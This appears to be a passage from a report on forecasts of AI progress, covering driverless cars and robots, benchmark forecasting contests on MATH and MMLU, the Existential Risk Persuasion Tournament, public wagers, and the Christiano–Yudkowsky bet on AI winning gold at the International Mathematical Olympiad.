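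Holson and Brooks disagree about whether more of the same data will be enough. Holson had assumed that a robot would need a sense of touch to spread peanut butter or turn a key, and was surprised that extra video demonstrations were enough. He still expects each step towards coping with unfamiliar settings to take about ten times as much data. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because their training methods largely ignore the forces and inertia a physical body has to deal with. Physical Intelligence's quick success on short tasks is evidence against Brooks's view, but nobody has yet shown that the same method works in an ordinary, cluttered home.

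A shortage of data explains much less of the delay in radiology and driverless cars. Hospitals had large archives of scans, and car companies could record as much ordinary driving as they were willing to pay for. But they could not easily record unusual events, such as every traffic light in a district going dark.

For cars, the most important factor is that serious failures are rare. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles, which the company equates to roughly five lifetimes of driving. A driverless car can therefore perform impressively for a year and still be much more dangerous than a person, and its builders need many millions of miles to find out. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson notes that he could not buy a ride until 2024. The executives seem to have treated a good demonstration as evidence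 that the product was nearly finished.

Errors matter in radiology too, but a radiologist can check the software's work, so hospitals can use an imperfect system long before they could let it work alone. Danger explains little of the delay in robots that do laundry, where a mistake leaves a shirt crumpled. It matters more for heavy robots that walk near people and may fall on them, and for robots that would lift frail patients out of bed.

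Regulation and cost have slowed driverless taxis mainly since the technology began to work. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to charging for rides within months, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026). Expansion is also expensive, and the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost about $2 billion on sales of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. But regulation does little to explain why the forecasts for 2017 to 2021 failed, because no company then had a car that could do what executives had promised, even if every law had allowed it.

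Cost may become the main obstacle for household robots once they are reliable. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, at an average of $164 each in computing charges. After researchers rewrote the software linking the model to the arms, it succeeded every time, but each attempt still cost almost $13 and typically took four minutes.

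## Forecasting contests and wagers on language models, 2021 to 2023

While the dates for driverless cars and household robots slipped, language models improved much faster than forecasters expected. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. In a contest that opened the following month, forecasters turned out within a year to have expected too little.

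### MATH and MMLU

Forecasters in the contest predicted scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models and came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, which the system has to answer without multiple-choice options. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he could pick. The answer is seven, because he can pick six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. A computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40% on a sample, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language model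 in 2021 scored 6.9%.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from high-school physics to professional law and medicine. In one question, a ball dropped from rest accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, and the test-taker must choose its acceleration just after someone throws it downwards instead, ignoring air resistance. The options are 9.8, more than 9.8, less than 9.8, or impossible to say without knowing the speed of the throw. The answer is 9.8, because gravity is the only force on the ball once it leaves the hand. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

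*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* argued that if accuracy kept rising so slowly with model size, substantial progress on the benchmark would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. At least one person told its creators that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create both benchmarks, commissioned the contest in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and the contest's version of CIFAR-10 tests how well a system classifies pictures subtly altered to fool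 it.

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so each earned an average of only about $20 a question. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check their stated uncertainty as well as their best guesses. The table shows the first round.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
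| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the crowd had considered 90% likely. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. The crowd had expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, but AI nearly reached it in 2022.

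The MATH score came from Minerva, a large language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working, answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day that counted for the forecast. Had it published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The crowd would still have underestimated the pace of progress, but the first round's results wouldn't have shown it.

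The prizes were small, the website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and most of them were used to questions about politics, but these factors explain only part of the miss. Eli Lifland, a respected forecaster and later a co-author of *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* that he finished 70th out of 146 despite missing badly on two questions, as the crowd had. Lifland thought the limit on distributions might explain the miss on MMLU, but that even without it the MATH result would very probably have fallen in the top 5% of the forecast.

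Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The group could make its distribution as wide as it liked and was forecasting for 2026, four years later. Even so, it gave about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be no higher than 50.3%.

Forecasters could reasonably have allowed for more uncertainty. Few people had tried MATH yet, and scores on a new benchmark can jump when researchers first work on it seriously. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That was not enough to justify predicting 50% on MATH, but it was a good reason to give high scores more than a tiny chance.

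### The second round

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some forecasters did much better this time. Steinhardt entered the second round personally. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how Steinhardt and the research group first spent an hour listing considerations, looking up data, and making, discussing and revising forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the MATH result came at the 41st percentile of the resulting forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The pooled forecast on Metaculus did slightly better.

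The Hypermind crowd forecast MATH well but again missed badly on MMLU. In July 2022 its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would have given 74.2%. One participant suspected that the Hypermind forecasters were less well informed, and that showing them the current score had pulled their forecasts down. The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

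Steinhardt based the MATH forecast on a July 2022 list of possible improvements, such as a larger model or better ways of getting it to work in steps, with a rough gain for each. Steinhardt found a total gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine, and the score rose by about 19. Steinhardt later guessed that the largest single gain, about 8 points, came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. The list had included better step-by-step reasoning but had left out that larger models usually also learn from more data.

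Steinhardt acknowledged that two results were too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast benchmarks. The judge of this round was also a competitor. The original forecasts looked even worse by September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored about 95% on MATH. In August 2021, the crowd had expected a score of 52% in June 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-term risks to humanity in general. Participants worked through 172 questions until October, first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and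 for explanations that helped others forecast better.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, this design was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce forecasts that both groups could accept. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes the risks of AI very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also much more likely than the superforecasters to drop out.

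By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three concerned scores on the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

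| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups had thought a fourth outcome, AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even less likely. Including it brings the average probability to 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

Three surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, which proves little because a result given a 9% chance should still happen about one time in eleven. If the benchmarks had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three outcomes would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 43. The implied chances were actually higher, because one good general model can raise all three scores at once. It is still fair to conclude that superforecasters seriously underestimated the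 pace, and that experts did so to a lesser degree.

Minerva also showed a difference between the groups. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, a score Minerva had almost reached by the end of June 2022. Steinhardt thought they had failed to foresee Minerva, but allowed that some may have run out of time to take it into account. They later raised their forecasts. One participant cited the first round of Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". By the end, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

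### Why the two groups tied

Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have fallen around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

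The questions on climate technology help to explain the tie. Forecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, with a median forecast of $4.50 a kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

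The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about language models but less accurate about hydrogen. Doubting forecasts of rapid change is useful across many subjects, which may be why superforecasters do it, but it led to poor forecasts about AI after 2021. The tie over 38 questions therefore doesn't show that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI.

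### "No change" was hard to beat

The Institute compared the participants' forecasts with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The first assumes that nothing changes, so a price stays where it is and an unusual event does not occur. The second assumes that the recent trend continues. The typical individual participant did not beat either rule.

Forecasters did less badly than that result suggests, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the two rules are very hard to beat on those. "No change" would have failed completely on MATH, where the best score had just jumped by more than 40 points and kept rising. But recognising such a case in advance helped on only a few of the 38 questions, and a forecaster could easily lose that advantage by predicting change elsewhere.

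The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about later

The tournament's organisers also wanted to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, above all from AI. If the more worried participants had been consistently better at forecasting the next three years, that would have been some reason to trust their long-run forecasts more.

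The Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a weak test, though, because the participants' accuracy scores were close together, many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at estimating the 2024 price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The tournament therefore can't settle the argument, and the lack of correlation doesn't show that everyone's long-run views are equally good.

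Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, which fits the second explanation.

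Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. By the time the two sides met, they had been working for months and many were losing motivation. Others thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such a complicated subject. Both complaints are plausible, but the tournament had no comparison group that could separate the effects of these problems from those of stubbornness.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of the experts answered. The Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects new forecasts.

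### Caplan against Barnett on economics exams

Forecasters put more of their reputation at risk in a public wager than in a contest. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tested ChatGPT on his latest labour economics midterm and gave it 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan had never lost a public bet that had come due when Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, bet him that an AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029.

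That March OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 73 on the same exam, an A on Caplan's marking scale. Some readers suspected that the exam or discussion of it had got into the model's training data. Caplan then gave GPT-4 a newer exam, and it earned another A. He admitted he was very surprised.

The bet required five As, so two did not decide it, but they showed that Caplan had badly misjudged the pace of progress. He had doubted that AI would do this reliably within six years, and a model released about two months later was getting As. Models have improved enormously since then, and a fair marking of six exams now seems very unlikely to go against Barnett. Caplan marks the exams himself, which could have been a problem in a close case, but his marking of GPT-4 went against his own interest.

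### Alexander's pictures

A smaller bet by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, caused more argument. In mid-2022, image generators could produce a beautiful picture of a cat or a hat but often mixed up which object had which property. A reader called Vitor thought this was a deep weakness that larger models would not fix. Alexander bet $100 that they would fix it by June 2025.

They agreed on five descriptions that were easy to get wrong, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. An AI system would get ten attempts at each description, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one attempt got every detail right.

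Alexander declared victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Google would not let users generate people with the model, so the pictures showed robots instead. Vitor and many readers objected to the substitution and disputed whether some details were correct. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o produced pictures that met the terms, and Vitor conceded.

The milestone was on time under the one-fifth rule, since the settled result put it within a few months of a deadline three years away. It would have been almost three years early if Alexander's first claim had stood. The terms had seemed precise, with exact descriptions and a fixed number of attempts, but neither man had specified what would happen if a company refused to draw a human being.

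### Marcus's challenge to Musk

The largest stake had no opponent. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises claims about AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out the terms. AI would have to do at least three of these five things by 2029:

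1. Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and why they are in conflict.
2. Read a novel and answer questions about it reliably, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining together existing libraries.
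5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus had drawn up the list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly of Long Bets offered to host the bet alongside the Kurzweil–Kapor wager. Musk had not replied when the article appeared, and no bet followed.

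The list is still useful as a forecast because it divides a vague claim about AGI into tasks that people can test separately. The cooking task looks the furthest off because robots still work poorly in unfamiliar homes, but AI could fail it and still pass overall. The coding and proof tasks look much closer than they did in 2022, since AI systems now write long programs and translate many written proofs into a form that computers can check.

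How close depends on how a judge reads "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary". Few programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug, so on the strictest reading the fourth task would require more than human ability, even though the test is for human-like intelligence. On a looser reading, a good record on a large sample of programs would be enough. Marcus and Wadhwa did not say in their article how many programs, novels or proofs an AI would have to get right.

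## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: forecasts and the 2025 result

Both groups of forecasters in the XPT had thought gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) the least likely of the four AI results that surprised them. The IMO, held since 1959, is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. The problems need no calculus, but professional mathematicians can fail to solve the hardest ones.

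Contestants must write a full proof for each of six problems. Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect total is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress. Organisers fix a marking scheme before the exam, and coordinators then go through each team's solutions with its leader. Chen (2025), who has worked as a coordinator, describes this process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*.

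The medal cut-offs depend on how well the contestants did that year. About 8% of them get gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. In three of the ten contests up to 2024, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven, five were needed. This matters for forecasts about AI because a paper that people find hard lowers the cut-off, even if most of its problems suit a computer.

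### The Grand Challenge of 2019

In September 2019 a group of computer scientists and mathematicians proposed gold at the IMO as a goal for AI, in a project that de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, announced to users of Lean. Leonardo de Moura had created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The IMO Grand Challenge proposed these rules:

1. The AI receives each problem in Lean and has to return a proof in Lean, which the software must be able to check within ten minutes.
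2. A proof earns full marks or nothing.
3. The AI has four and a half hours for each set of three problems, as people do, but can use any amount of computing power.
4. It cannot use the internet.
5. Its developers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest.

The Lean requirement prevented disputes about marking, and the open-source rule let other people reproduce the result. Neither rule concerns an AI's mathematical ability, but both later mattered a great deal to people who had bet on the outcome.

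The founders did not expect a quick win. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, de Moura said that if Lean had entered the 2020 contest, "we'd probably get a zero". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a member of the team, said computers couldn't have the kind of idea that opens Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. He hoped a program might instead try thousands of ideas and reject them until it stumbled on the right one.

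### The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager

Two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI used the Grand Challenge to test a much broader disagreement. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, expected AI to improve fairly steadily and to cause rapid economic growth well before it became powerful enough to be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought trends could break without warning and AI might transform the world before it had changed the economy much. Each complained that the other had made too few predictions, and in November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years.

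Yudkowsky and Christiano found very few forecasts on which they disagreed, but the IMO Grand Challenge was one. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving lacked one key idea, and said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI met the challenge in 2024. Christiano extrapolated roughly from published results and put the chance of that at about 1%. For success by the end of 2025, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% and Christiano less than 4%.

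Christiano then looked at the contest papers from 2011 to 2020 and asked how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. He could imagine it winning gold in two of the ten years, thought gold would be tough but possible in four, and thought it unlikely in the other four. He had forgotten how often four solutions were enough for gold. He also thought existing methods could already handle many geometry problems and some kinds of inequality and equation. He raised his forecast to 8% for gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and gave 4% for solving the hardest problem in any of them. He published both figures in February 2022, and they are reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Yudkowsky's figure stayed at 16%.

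They bet no money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a measure of how much more an observer should trust his forecasts relative to Christiano's. An observer who starts by trusting the two men equally can multiply each one's weight by the probability he gave to what happened:

- If AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. One bit is a doubling, so he gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
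- If it does not, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095 in Christiano's favour, and he gains log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits.

The amounts are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. A result short of gold would have surprised neither of them, so it would have been weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. Christiano would have needed between seven and eight wins of that size to make up for one loss. The terms were still fair, because each man could expect to gain on average by his own estimate of the chance of gold, Christiano about 0.04 bits at 8% and Yudkowsky about 0.05 bits at 16%.

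Because the score depended on the exact probabilities, Christiano advised Yudkowsky to state a higher one if he believed it. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, a gold medal would have gained him two bits. Christiano withdrew a suggestion that observers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had not agreed on exact resolution criteria. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", which a system could show by solving old Olympiad problems it had not seen in training. Christiano meant that an AI built before a contest would win gold on that contest's new problems. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he said on Manifold that he would have given a probability of about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher one if they could attempt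 any old paper at any time. He said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, the two had not been predicting the same event.

Christiano also set out how he would judge the result. Developers had to finalize the system before 15 July 2025 and keep to four and a half hours a day. The AI could write its proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, but it had to submit one proof per problem and would get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the one that succeeded. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and neither he nor Yudkowsky cared whether the software was open source.

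### What other forecasters expected

The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and its experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table compares these forecasts with the wager and with Manifold's price shortly before the 2025 contest. The last column gives each forecast's squared error (the Brier score for a single question), given that AI won gold.

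| Forecaster | Made | Chance of gold by 2025 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | early 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | late 2021 | at least 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold | mid-2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

All five scored worse than a coin-flip forecast, which would have scored 0.25. Manifold's figure isn't a fair comparison because its forecasters had three more years of evidence than the others. By the same arithmetic as in the wager, the experts gained 1.9 bits on the superforecasters, and Yudkowsky gained 2.8. One event can't show that Yudkowsky is a good forecaster of AI in general, but it is fairly strong evidence against anyone who thought gold nearly impossible.

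At least one forecaster had been more confident and in early 2023 bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that AI would win gold by 2026. The terms allowed closed software.

Metaculus asked a harder question, when an open-source AI would win gold. In late 2021 the median forecast was 2039. By autumn 2024, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* gave a median of July 2026, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2025 to October 2028. The median was almost unchanged in mid-2025, at June 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The community had brought its date forward by about 13 years in three years, which made the later forecast much more useful but also shows that the first was of little use.

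Manifold's price moved mostly on news. In July 2024 a website published and soon retracted a report that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, and the price rose by about 20 percentage points. The official announcement raised it by about 30 points. One trader's comment put the price at 69% around that time, but it had fallen to 45% by the eve of the 2025 contest. A stricter Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 paper, was at 52%.

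Traders had some reason for doubt. In March 2025, leading language models had scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest of the same format. They had trained largely on problems with short answers that a computer could check, so they often got the answer without being able to prove it. Google DeepMind had published very little about its Olympiad system since the silver medal. Even Alexander Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that later won gold, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had thought a win "really unlikely in 2025".

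### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry scored 28 points, one short of gold. It combined two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three others. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the human contestants. Staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took three days to solve one of them. When Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result to Lean users, Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim silver after three days on one problem, since the students would also have solved far more with that much time. AlphaProof found the answers itself by generating several hundred candidates, ruling out many with counterexamples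 and trying to prove the rest. Some people had suspected that the Lean versions gave the answers away, because AlphaProof's final statements contained them.

AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which almost no contestant managed. The problem asks for a proof about functions that satisfy a certain equation. A person would normally build up general facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the equation repeatedly in a long case-by-case argument, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, which Epoch AI thought required more original ideas.

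### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points on that year's problems, exactly the cut-off for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score for an advanced version of Gemini. Both models solved the first five problems completely and scored no points on the sixth.

Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which few people had expected from the first winner. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was the most likely route to gold. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to Wei's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. According to Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Wei attributed the result to general methods rather than techniques built for one narrow task.

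According to SpaceDaily, the Olympiad's own graders marked Gemini's proofs, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs instead. Dolinar also said that the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

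The public could not yet use either model. *MathArena* (2025), which tested models on new contests so that they couldn't have trained on the answers, found that the best publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems. Under the terms set out for scoring forecasts, the companies had demonstrated gold-level performance in July 2025 but had not made it available.

### Full marks in 2026

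A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on the Shanghai contest's problems: Huawei, with a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, with dots-note-3.0. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said that it received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to submit its solutions within a time limit with no human help, and sent them to the Olympiad's organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of the three in its family, and the company planned to release it openly (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

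By then, gold no longer required a secret model. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four leading systems and reported a perfect 42 points for each. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a separate test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 30 for 12 cents, which Cline counted as gold. The median human score was 16. Informal marks need some caution, since Kimi K3 got full marks from Das but only 35 points in Cline's test.

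### Who won the bets

The 2025 results did not meet the Grand Challenge's conditions, because they included no Lean proofs and neither company had released its model. Members of the project's forum discussed this on the day of Google's announcement, in the thread *gdm claims gold medal*, begun by Thaman (2025). One participant suggested relaxing the open-source and Lean rules, since the Olympiad's graders had verified the proofs. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard said the challenge had "absolutely" been intended to require open-source methods and proof-checking software. Another company, Harmonic, produced computer-checked proofs of the same five problems, which was closer to what the founders had wanted.

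Some traders lost money because of how a market's terms were written. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a market with about $1 million in trades on whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of 2025. The terms left the decision to the Grand Challenge and to a second contest, the AIMO Prize, which offers $5 million for a publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard. Neither recognised a winner in time, and "No" ended up trading at 99.9 cents on the dollar. A trader who had correctly predicted how well AI would do at the mathematics could therefore lose nearly the whole stake.

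Yudkowsky won the wager with Christiano. Two companies announced gold within about a week of the contest, each with five complete solutions, and said they had kept to the time limit. These results met both Christiano's stricter terms and Yudkowsky's looser ones, so the dispute about deadlines didn't affect the outcome. Manifold's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, turned out better. He had defined the hardest problem as usually the sixth, but as the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. The third problem therefore counted in 2024, when AlphaProof solved the sixth but not the third. In 2025 the sixth problem was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it.

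Christiano blamed his low forecast for gold partly on a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. In 2022 he had written that an early gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves extremely fast once it becomes powerful, from 30% to 50%. He thought it might also raise his probability of world-transforming AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

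The medal is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth or sudden. The best announced scores were 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, a gain of seven points, or one problem, each year with no obvious leap. This steady trend doesn't show much, because different systems earned the scores under different conditions and 42 is the maximum. Forecasters were surprised mostly by how quickly AI had reached 28, and in 2022 Christiano had no series of scores from which to extrapolate.

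### Whether the gold showed anything new

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the year's problems had given AI almost no chance to show a new ability. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that AI solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level that Chen calls "brutal" and had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the US contest. The 2025 exam therefore showed only that AI's ability was somewhere between medium and brutal, which was already known.

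The third problem, the hardest that the models solved, illustrates Epoch AI's point. It concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Contestants must find the smallest constant c such that, for every such f, f(n) is never more than c × n. An obvious first step is to set b equal to a. Since f(a) divides f(a)^f(a), it must also divide aᵃ. Trying prime numbers next reveals much more, and a few further steps lead to the answer, 4. The models solved the problem in much the same way as people did.

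The sixth problem is easy to state but offers no such path. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but the best arrangement uses only 2,112. No language model found that number, and proving that it is the minimum is even harder than finding it.

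Some evidence from public models supports Epoch AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the third problem in one of its attempts in the *MathArena* test and came close on two others, although each attempt involved choosing among 32 candidate solutions. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles also reported getting gold-level performance from that model without further training, by organising its work differently. Epoch AI did see one real advance, in reliability. The companies' models had one submission per problem and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check automatically.

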